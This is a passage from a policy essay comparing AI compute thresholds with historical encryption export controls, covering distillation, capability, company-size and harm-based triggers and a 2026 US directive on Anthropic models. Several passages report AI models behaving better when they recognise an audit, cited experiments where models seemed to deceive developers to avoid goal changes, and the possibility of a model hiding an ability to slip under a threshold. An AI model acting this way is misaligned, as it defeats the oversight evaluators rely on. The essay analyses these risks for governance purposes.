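Nesov guesses that one of the recent Opus models may have learned partly from a larger Mythos model in this way. If so, McCandlish's figures reflect distillation as well as better methods. A developer that distils its own large model has crossed the threshold at least once, so a regulator already knows the company, but one that learns from another developer's model may never cross it.

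The scanned PGP books are a close parallel from the history of encryption controls, since two people's work served every later user. A small model distilled from a larger one also benefits from expensive earlier work, but less completely, because it is usually weaker than the larger model, while a copied program is as strong as the original.

Further training can also make a model much more capable after its main training run. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss (0.904), and o3's is barely lower at 0.902. Yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index, according to 机器之心. For comparison, the difference between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 was 4.7 points. Kaplan attributes such jumps to large-scale reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not reflect. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit based on loss would have stopped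 the weaker model first.

Compute thresholds do somewhat better here because both the European and Californian totals include later training by the same developer. But the scores don't measure how many operations that training took, so they can't be used to work out how much of the improvement a total would have reflected.

Further training is easier to keep out of the count when an outsider does it. Fine-tuning someone else's model usually takes far too little computing to bring the company doing it under the European or Californian rules. Anyone can copy a model whose developer has published the weights, and Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Fortify similarly strengthened the encryption in Netscape's browser after export. Fine-tuning can't add ability as cheaply or predictably as Fortify added encryption strength, but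 in both cases the rule measures the product before the user changes it.

Splitting work across many sites is less of a problem for the definition of a compute threshold than it was for the per-machine limits on computer exports, because the threshold applies to total compute, which stays the same if a developer trains one model across ten data centres. But splitting a run makes it harder to detect, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that regulators have no independent technical way to verify that a developer has not used distributed training, distillation or fine-tuning to get round a threshold. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering their maximum size, but concedes that smaller limits would make monitoring more intrusive.

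Barnett calls continued progress in methods "almost impossible" to reverse. A government can close a data centre or seize chips, but it can't make researchers forget how to train a model with less compute. Strong encryption code posed the same problem once it had left the United States.

### Staying below a threshold on purpose

Encryption companies openly designed products to fit the limit, as Netscape did with its export browser. AI developers have less reason to stay under a compute threshold. The duties California imposes cost little compared with a training run of 10^26 operations, and training with less compute usually produces a weaker model, as Heim and Koessler argue.

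Anthropic's figures are weak evidence of deliberate avoidance. McCandlish attributed them to more efficient training, and the company wants a threshold that would cover more of its models. But a developer that wanted to avoid the law could produce the same figures, and a regulator would struggle to tell the difference without records of the developer's plans.

The incentive would grow if crossing a threshold stopped a model's development instead of adding paperwork. Kaplan's objections to a limit on pretraining loss show how developers might respond without cheating. As 机器之心 summarises the argument, a developer could change the final phase of pretraining in ways that made the loss look worse without harming the finished product, and customers would not care about the loss. It could also start from a smaller, cheaper model and rely on much more reinforcement learning. A threshold on total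 compute leaves less room for this, since reinforcement learning counts toward the total, but a developer could still use fewer operations for pretraining and get more ability from each one it used for reinforcement learning.

Kaplan thinks that shift could make models less safe, because intense reinforcement learning magnifies any mistake in how a developer rewards the model. In an automated audit of four Claude models that had the same later training, the larger models misbehaved less. Scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan called the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better partly because it recognised the audit.

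## How far does the comparison with encryption hold?

Opponents of strict AI controls often cite the limits on encryption exports as a warning. James Lewis counts those limits among several American export control failures and used them to argue against the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule. The comparison came up again in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models. A sponsored post on the website of ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security specialists, described the fight over PGP and concluded that "you can't create export controls on mathematics".

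Applied to compute thresholds, the argument has three premises:

1. A fixed number goes out of date when the technology it measures improves quickly.
2. The thing that the rule restricts spreads anyway.
3. The rule then burdens mainly the people who obey it, and the government drops it.

The first premise holds for AI. The second holds more for finished models than for the means to train them, and the third depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. The table compares cryptography export controls with compute-based AI rules on the most important points.

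| | Encryption limits | AI compute thresholds | Position of AI thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it takes to exceed the number | A small change to a program | A training run costing tens of millions of dollars or more | Better |
| Who can exceed it | Any competent programmer | Companies with large computing clusters | Better |
| Usual trigger | A licence requirement | Reports, tests and published documents | Better |
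| Effect on the product's user | Weaker protection | No weakening of the product | Better |
| What the number measures | The work of a brute-force search, exactly | The danger of a model, loosely | Worse |
| What makes the number out of date | Faster and cheaper hardware | Hardware and better training methods | Worse |
| Change after release | Strength stays the same unless someone alters the program | Further training and longer running times add ability | Worse |
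| Copying | Anyone can copy a program | Anyone can copy published weights | Same |

### Does the number go out of date?

Key-length limits and compute thresholds both go out of date, but compute thresholds do so faster and less predictably. The cost of a brute-force search depends only on hardware, so critics of DES could predict in 1976 how fast that cost would fall, and they were about right. Nobody can make a similar prediction for a threshold of 10^26 operations while estimates of yearly progress in training methods range from 3-fold to 60-fold. The 512-bit limit on RSA keys is a closer parallel to AI thresholds, because mathematicians found faster ways to factor large numbers while computers were also improving.

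Training compute is an especially poor guide to narrow abilities. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can. Its training took fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed, so even the special threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order would have missed it. A threshold low enough to catch it would also catch many harmless models, so Heim and colleagues think compute rules suit dangers that come from a few very large models.

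They also distinguish between relative and absolute ability. Better training methods only partly undermine a threshold meant to cover whichever models lead the field, because the leading developers use those methods too and can spend more on computing than anyone else. But if the aim is to cover every model that can do a particular dangerous thing, the threshold has to keep falling as methods improve, until it covers developers too small and numerous to monitor. Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 weakens the first half of this argument, because it suggests that a threshold can stop covering the leading models too.

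But a rule does not necessarily end when its threshold becomes outdated. The 56-bit limit is still on the Commerce Control List, decades after EFF's machine broke a key of that length. Governments abandoned the stricter uses of key length because they cost companies money and buyers could get strong encryption elsewhere.

### Does the restricted thing spread anyway?

Export controls on digital goods have been far less effective than controls on physical ones, as Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*. AI involves both kinds of goods, because a model's weights are a file but training the model requires a building full of chips.

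The hardware needed for large training runs has no counterpart in the history of encryption. Users could exceed the 40-bit limit with a free program, Fortify, but a developer that wants to exceed 10^25 training operations has to rent or buy a great deal of hardware, at a cost of about $45 million on A100 chips. Heim and colleagues point out that large training runs are hard to hide because they use thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and that only a few companies can make such chips. In March 2024 they counted three or four models above the European threshold, whereas Hoffman and colleagues had counted 805 foreign encryption products in 1999. The number of models above 10^25 has since grown, but training one is still beyond the means of a few volunteers.

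Once a developer publishes a model's weights, they can spread as freely as PGP did. Most of the leading American models, however, stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so customers use them without ever holding a copy. The ISACA post, which itself draws the analogy with encryption, acknowledges that access to a hosted model can end overnight. Anthropic switched off two models worldwide on the evening it received the government's letter, which Philip Zimmermann could not have done with PGP.

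Hosting a model does not stop foreign developers from building an equal one. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had less access to advanced chips but released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. Better memory management and synthetic data were part of how DeepSeek did this. Chatham House concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented".

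That sentence criticises relying on chip export controls alone. Chatham House still recommends compute thresholds as one of several layers. Governments would also limit the queries people can run on powerful models and check who uses such models through the cloud. An adversary would find it much harder to get round all of these at once, provided allied countries adopted the same layers and left no gaps between them.

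Lewis goes further and says AI and its chips are no different from earlier technologies that the United States tried to withhold. When the United States blocked satellite exports to China in the late 1990s, European companies began to make their own components, and China kept developing its rockets. Turkey, refused American drones, built a drone industry that now competes with the American one. Foreign makers of satellites and encryption advertised their products as free of American export controls.

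Lewis picked these cases of a government refusing to sell something because they went wrong. He does mention a few successes, such as the controls on designs for military jet engine parts, which concentrated on the know-how needed to build the parts. Training a leading model also takes expertise and expensive equipment, but a finished model, unlike an engine, can be copied onto a disk. The comparison with engines also weakens as training methods become public.

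American export controls have recently shifted from digital goods to physical ones. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed the diffusion rule's control on model weights, which the Commerce Department had not enforced since May 2025. The same rule set a new threshold for hardware, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". About 760 of NVIDIA's H100 chips provide that much. Running for a year at 40 percent of their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic, those chips could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the European training threshold.

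The new threshold counts the combined computing power of data centres linked to work as one, whereas the old limits on computer exports applied to each machine. Physical controls still fail to stop some shipments. Chatham House describes chip smuggling as reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore as alleged routes. The November rule extended licence requirements to both countries because of that risk.

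### Does the burden lead to repeal?

The encryption limits left foreign customers with a weaker product, which gave German banks a good reason to buy from Brokat instead. The compute thresholds now in force do not give customers this reason to switch, because a developer that publishes a safety framework or reports an incident can still sell the same model to everyone. Foreign rivals may also be covered, because the EU AI Act applies to any developer that offers its model in the European Union, wherever the model was trained.

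Reporting is still a burden, and David Sacks's complaint about small companies shows that a threshold can attract opponents even if it blocks no sales. But encryption exporters had a much stronger grievance than developers who have to file a report, because they could say that the rule was losing them foreign customers and failing to stop anyone determined to get strong encryption.

The United States has already dropped AI rules, though not in the order that the third premise describes. A change of government ended Biden's reporting requirement, which President Trump revoked on taking office. The expected burden was enough to end the diffusion rule before companies had to comply with it, and so before anyone could evade it. Morrison Foerster reports protests from industry and from American allies, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*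 (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's view that the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence to export or transfer its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The requirement applied to transfers "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

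Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds for the controls. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company privately, in what officials call an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

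Two parts of the order were new. It treated a model itself as controlled technology, whereas the diffusion rule had covered only weights. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau that power, which suggests that some legislators thought it did not already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the order exceeded the government's authority.

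The directive was not based on any published threshold. The letter named two families of models and gave no reason for restricting them. The diffusion rule's threshold of 10^26 operations was still in the regulations but was not being enforced. Even if enforced, that rule would not have stopped foreign customers from using the models, because it controlled exports of model weights, which those customers never received.

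The government's worry was apparently hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials believed that someone had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and that other departments had not formally reviewed it (S&P Global, 2026). Neither Anthropic nor Kessler named a level of hacking ability at which a model would need a licence.

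In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), four members from both parties asked whether other models, including ones with published weights, had the same abilities, and whether the department had tested them all by one standard. One of the four, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act a month later. A developer can work out whether its next model will cross 10^26 operations, but it could not work out whether it would get a letter like the one Anthropic received.

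Critics of technical thresholds tend to overlook the advantage of a clear number. In *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI*, the security specialist Dave Aitel criticised a 2020 control on image-recognition software because it contained no numbers and described steps common to most machine learning. He argued that good export rules give companies a figure that leaves no room for interpretation. But he also thought controls make most sense when other countries lack the technology and cannot easily recreate it, and a clear number does not help meet that condition.

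The directive lasted 18 days. More than 120 security and technology professionals quickly signed an open letter against it, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Some people who lost access had been using the models to find and fix software flaws, so the directive may have left users less safe. On 26 June the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls.

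Michael Aaron Cody (2026) takes the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to maintain while similar models are available elsewhere (*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*). This is the foreign availability argument from the 1990s. It may be right, but 18 days is too short to show that anyone switched to a rival or copied anything. The government also gave a different explanation. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government.

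On that account, the restriction gave the government leverage over companies. In 1996 the Clinton administration had likewise let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery. President Trump's June 2026 executive order asks developers to show new models to the government before release, and calls this voluntary. Kessler told the committee that companies that did not take part now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The Trump administration has bargained in a similar way over chips, allowing some sales of NVIDIA's H200 to China but putting a 25 percent tariff on the chips.

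### Bans and reporting duties

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply to Lewis that his examples are bans, which fail in a different way from reporting duties. An export ban is meant to keep a product from certain people, so it fails once they get an equivalent from anywhere, as happened with one legal copy of PGP in Bremen. A reporting duty is meant to inform officials about what developers are building, so if the threshold misses one model, officials still have the reports on the others.

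A reporting duty is also easier to correct than an export control. Changing the permitted key length could not bring back encryption programs that were already abroad. A compute threshold applies to each new model, so a corrected threshold takes effect with the next large training run.

This reply is correct but incomplete, because the failure of a reporting duty is harder to notice than the failure of a ban. People noticed when the encryption limits failed because exporters complained about lost sales and volunteers broke keys in public contests. A developer whose model falls below a reporting threshold avoids some paperwork and has no reason to complain, and outsiders can't check how much compute it used. Officials learned that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below 10^26 from the company's voluntary disclosure. A compute threshold could therefore stay in force longer than the encryption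 limits did while missing more and more of what it was meant to find.

The reply also holds only while crossing the threshold requires no more than a report. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model above the threshold could also be subject to a suspension order. Heim and colleagues accept intervention before harm occurs where the possible harm is too large for any company to compensate for. But a developer under such an order would lose sales to foreign competitors, as the encryption exporters did. It would also have the same reason to train its next model just below the threshold or to lobby for a higher one.

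## Would thresholds based on capability or company size last longer?

A threshold based on company size would probably last longer than one based on compute, because the list of leading AI companies changes more slowly than the methods they use. A capability threshold would follow the danger more closely, but developers can test a model's capabilities only once it exists. Some proposals also name an amount of harm, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

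| Basis | What it measures | When the answer is available | Who usually measures it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in training | Before training, as an estimate | The developer | Training runs grow; better methods need less compute |
| Capability | Results on tests of dangerous skills | During or after training | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Tests become too easy or miss new skills |
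| Company size | Revenue or research spending | Every year, and in advance from budgets | Accountants | Slowly, through inflation and industry growth |
| Harm | Deaths, injuries or damage | After the event, or earlier as a forecast | Investigators or evaluators | The number hardly ages, but forecasts do |

### Capability thresholds

AI companies already use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 linked particular abilities to particular safety measures. At a 2024 summit in South Korea, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each company could choose what to measure, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes. A company might decide, for example, that any model able to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus needs extra protection. It would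 then test each new model for that ability and, if it found it, add safeguards before going ahead.

More efficient training does not weaken a capability threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. Its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations, yet it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A threshold for coding skill would have covered it regardless of compute. Export officials could have applied the same approach to encryption by measuring how hard a product was to break instead of counting the bits in its key. They would then have noticed that the Danish program with a nominal 56-bit key was weaker than a true 40-bit one.

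The EU AI Act also relies partly on capability. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, with no fixed figure. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider before it designates a model that has not crossed 10^25 operations, including the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and reach. The Act presumes a wide reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

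A threshold based on comparison with the most advanced models never needs a new number, but it tracks the leading companies' progress rather than the danger. If the best model of 2026 can help someone build a weapon, it will still be able to in 2028, when it may be too far behind to count as high-impact. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, to develop a definition based on the abilities that create the risks. That would avoid the problem, but the agency would have to identify those abilities.

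### What the tests can miss

Developers can't use capability tests to determine whether a planned training run needs oversight, because the tests come too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a dangerous ability may first appear during training, when it is hardest to assess. Heim and Koessler rule out capability tests as a first filter because such a filter has to use something officials can measure easily and early.

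Pretraining loss is available somewhat sooner, and Kaplan notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limits would then loosen as safety research progressed, instead of on a fixed date. But pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which now adds much of a model's ability.

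A successful test shows that a model can do something, while a failed one may only show that the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time. A capability threshold also has to specify how long the model may run and which tools it may use. Tests also become less useful as models improve, because once every new model gets nearly full marks, the scores can't show which one is more dangerous.

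Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 may have done in Kaplan's audit. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite early experiments in which models seemed to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, though researchers dispute how far such results apply outside the laboratory. A model that hid an ability in the same way would appear to fall below a capability threshold.

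Testing models one at a time can miss a danger that comes from combining them. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable agent that has no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Either might pass a test alone, but together they could pose a serious risk.

Their most troubling objection is that a capability threshold gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one brings new legal duties. The public depends heavily on what developers find. A law can reduce this problem by requiring every developer it covers to run the same tests, whatever the results, but it then needs another threshold to decide which developers to cover.

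### Who runs the tests?

Developers usually test their own models and decide what the results mean, and a company that sets its own threshold can also change it. ARI, an advocacy group, says that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, though it has an interest in making this claim because it wants binding federal rules.

Outside testers help, though they depend on the company for access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted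 material, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss.

Even METR, which had access to the redacted evidence, did not settle the matter. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. The State Department had a far easier job in the 1990s, when it could check an exportable cipher by sending a company test data and comparing the result with a known answer.

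California's SB 53 is designed to combine company expertise with outside checks. *Trust but Verify* explains that the law lets developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies powers to verify the developers' claims. This approach produces information even when nobody agrees where a capability threshold should be. It works less well if the government lacks the staff or access to check those claims.

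### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic voluntarily withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software.

A legal threshold for hacking ability would need more detail than that. Finding a software flaw and exploiting it are different skills, so whether a model crosses the threshold could depend on which one the testers measured.

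The restriction did not last long for models of this class. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A compute threshold could not have distinguished the two releases by their safeguards, because safeguards do not change how many operations a model took to train.

Three days later the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 as well, without naming a level of ability that the model had exceeded. Martindale (2026) reported in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* that foreign leaders feared arbitrary American rules could cut off their projects. A published capability threshold would not have resolved the disagreement about Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic and its customers would have known what the government was looking for.

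### Company-based triggers

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, proposed in 2025 that the law cover large AI developers instead of particular models. Ball now works at OpenAI, which such a law would cover. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

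They compare AI companies with banks. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous, so regulators can approve drugs one by one. But a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, because it needs constant monitoring and its developer keeps changing it.

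A company-based trigger also avoids many arguments about counting operations. Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy, and lawmakers who base a rule on compute must decide whether to count the repeated work. They must also decide how to treat a model that continues to learn while people use it. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a harder case, in which a developer uses a model above the threshold to discover a better design, then trains a new model with that design below the threshold. Under their rule, the new model needs no separate classification because the company is already covered.

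The same goes for deciding when a changed model counts as a new one. A covered company could report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found at regular intervals, and major decisions in between. The law could also cover risks that no test of a model would reveal, such as poor protection of a secret training method or an employee who sabotages safety systems.

Research spending is a particularly good measure because it includes the cost of experiments and synthetic data, which the American compute thresholds largely leave out. A developer that spends heavily to find an efficient method, then uses it in a small training run, would still cross a spending threshold. Revenue is a weaker measure because a company can build a powerful model before it earns much. SB 53 uses its $500 million revenue threshold only to decide which frontier developers have the heavier duties.

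A threshold set in dollars also goes out of date slowly. At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion loses about a quarter of its value in ten years, while the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds in one year, even at the lowest estimate that Barnett cites. As the industry grows, more companies will pass $1 billion, but officials can track that in company accounts without specialist knowledge of AI.

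Companies could try to evade the threshold by splitting their spending among several legal entities. Banking and labour law already have tests for treating connected companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such attempts to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. This is a fair answer for American companies with ordinary accounts, but it is less reassuring for a foreign developer whose accounts American officials cannot inspect.

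A small company with a dangerous model is a more serious problem. A training run of 10^25 operations costs about $45 million on A100 chips, so $1 billion would pay for 22 such runs. A company that copied published methods, or trained its model on a larger one's output, could also skip most of the research. Better methods therefore undermine a company-based trigger too, because they let companies below the threshold afford a given ability.

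Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this objection and say they have no very good answer. If a manageable number of smaller firms developed a particular kind of dangerous model, lawmakers could write another company-based rule for them. If dangerous models spread much further, restrictions on using or possessing them might threaten personal liberty and still fail without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would then favor heavy investment in defending critical infrastructure, partly with frontier AI. They maintain that the largest developers would still need separate rules because the most advanced models would pose distinct risks.

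A law could combine the two kinds of trigger by covering everything a company does once it has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations or spent $100 million on computing for one. The law would then apply to internal security and staff vetting, but the disputes about counting would return.

Company-based rules could also come from an industry body. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Critics fear that industry would capture it or that its rules would be stifling. The organisation would still need to define a frontier developer, and could base that definition on research spending.

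The United States made a similar change to its encryption controls in January 2000, when it began to judge exports mainly by the kind of product and buyer instead of by key strength. Regulators did not have to adjust the retail category as computers got faster. A spending threshold would likewise not need updating with each change in training methods, but it would be a less precise measure of the models themselves.

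### Harm-based triggers

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would let the government block a model only if it could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Whether the government must wait for the harm to happen before it can act matters more than the exact numbers. TechSpot joked that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths were apparently acceptable, but any numerical threshold is open to that complaint.

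SB 53 requires developers to report some incidents only after they cause harm, which is probably why it did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion. Pho reports that State Senator Scott Wiener considered this gap a mistake. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to plan in advance how to prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. A law that requires action only after such an event can help investigators but cannot prevent the event.

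Anthropic's draft also concerns harm that a model could cause in the future. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department. If the department then asked a federal court to block the model, Hashim reports, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model unblocked.

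These critics mainly worry that the procedure could delay action even when the evidence is good. They also doubt the evidence would be good. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects that if evaluators need no licence, they will compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The harm test would then depend on the same weak testing as a capability threshold, and would also require proof of how much damage might follow.

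A threshold based on forecasts of harm also needs a minimum probability. Without one, "could cause" is too broad, because almost any widely used software could conceivably contribute to a billion-dollar loss.

### Compute, capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, proposes using compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, then capability tests to determine which safeguards a model needs. The capability thresholds would be set according to an acceptable level of risk, which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be.

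Other industries already put numbers on acceptable risk. Under American aviation rules, failures that prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

A regulator might first decide how much an AI model may add to the yearly chance of a major biological attack. Specialists would then work out the steps from a user's first question to an attack, and estimate how much help at each step would push the risk over that limit. That level of help would be the capability threshold. Developers could test whether a model reaches it without estimating the chance of an attack each time, and the regulator could change it if new defences made an attack harder.

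Koessler and colleagues argue that decisions to release a model should not depend on risk estimates alone, because the estimates are still too unreliable and companies would have an incentive to produce low ones. Setting the acceptable level of risk means weighing benefits against harms and deciding how much safety is worth paying for, so they consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set it.

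Under this arrangement, a dangerous model below the compute threshold may never undergo the capability tests. Anthropic's December disclosure suggests that California's threshold of 10^26 operations is now too high to catch such models. A threshold based on research spending could replace it, because officials can also learn a company's budget before training starts.

### Does training compute belong in law at all?

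The AI researchers Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit disagreed over this question in 2026, with Achiam more sceptical of compute thresholds. Recent changes in training support his view. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 probably used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, though it greatly improved the model's abilities. Adding the two amounts together wrongly treats every operation as equally valuable.

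Epoch AI also found that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. At those rates, reasoning training would go from using a tenth as much compute as pretraining to using the same amount in four to seven months. That pace could not last much longer, because reasoning training would soon need more chips than developers had. But even a brief period of such growth can change what regulators can infer about a model from a total of 10^26 operations.

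The problem extends to international agreements. After Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN worried that plans to monitor every computing cluster large enough to train dangerous models might already be failing, because smaller clusters could soon train such models.

The main reason to keep compute in law is that there is no replacement that measures individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want to move away from compute, concede that nobody has found a better technical property of a model to use as a trigger. A spending threshold can identify a large developer before training, but it can't show which of the company's models to test first or detect an unusually large training run at a smaller company. Compute can help with both, as long as low training compute doesn't exempt a model from testing.

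## Which design features would help an AI threshold last?

Triggering only light obligations and reviewing the threshold regularly have the best historical support among the features that might help a compute threshold last. A threshold that moves automatically would address the main weakness of a fixed number, which is that it becomes outdated, but none of the AI laws in force sets its compute threshold that way. Most of these features also make the rule harder for developers to predict, because it can change.

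### Four hypothetical models

Suppose a regulator is deciding which of four models to cover. A large company trained a frontier model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Another large company used better methods to train an equally capable model with only 6 × 10^25. A start-up trained an ordinary, harmless model with 2 × 10^25. A small laboratory used 10^24 operations to train a model on text from a larger model, and published the weights. This distilled model is dangerously good at hacking. The regulator wants to cover every model except the start-up's.

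The table compares four possible rules. The largest run used 3 × 10^26 operations, so a tenth of it is 3 × 10^25. A model fails the capability test if testers find a specified dangerous ability.

| Model | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 | Over a tenth of the largest run | Over 10^25 plus large revenue, or a failed capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant (3 × 10^26) | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
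| Efficient frontier model (6 × 10^25) | Not caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Start-up's ordinary model (2 × 10^25) | Not caught | Caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Distilled open model (10^24) | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Caught if someone tests it |

The 10^26 threshold misses two dangerous models, one efficient and one distilled. Lowering it to 10^25 covers the efficient model, but it also covers the start-up's harmless model and still misses the distilled one.

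The relative threshold results in only one mistake, partly by luck. Without the giant, the largest run would have used 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would have been 6 × 10^24, and the rule would have covered the start-up. If a competitor now trains a model with 10^27 operations, the threshold rises to 10^26 and the efficient model is no longer covered, although it is as dangerous as before.

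In principle, the combined rule sorts all four models correctly, but the laboratory that made the distilled model has no duty to test it because the model falls below the 10^25 compute threshold. The regulator can download the public weights and run the test itself, but other people may have copied the model by then.

### A light trigger and a second test

Companies fought the 40-bit limit because exceeding it usually meant applying for a licence. They have little reason to fight today's 56-bit limit because most exporters who exceed it face little or no paperwork.

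An AI law could likewise require developers above the threshold to notify the regulator, run specified tests and report the results. Outside audits or limits on release would follow only if the tests found that the model had a specified ability. Heim and Koessler allow that heavier duties could depend on compute alone if the threshold is high enough to affect only a few well-resourced companies.

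*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes much stricter requirements, based on how the US government certifies aircraft. A developer planning a training run above a large compute threshold would need authorisation before training and approval before release. One of the five main challenges the proposal lists is that the threshold may not filter out safe models. A start-up wrongly covered by a certification rule couldn't begin training without permission, whereas under a reporting rule it would have to do some paperwork.

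A serious weakness of a light trigger is that it relies heavily on the second test, which can miss dangerous abilities and comes only after a model exists. The 56-bit limit is good evidence that light duties help a threshold stay in force, but it does little to show that the threshold stays useful, since almost every modern encryption product exceeds 56 bits.

### A stated purpose and a published method

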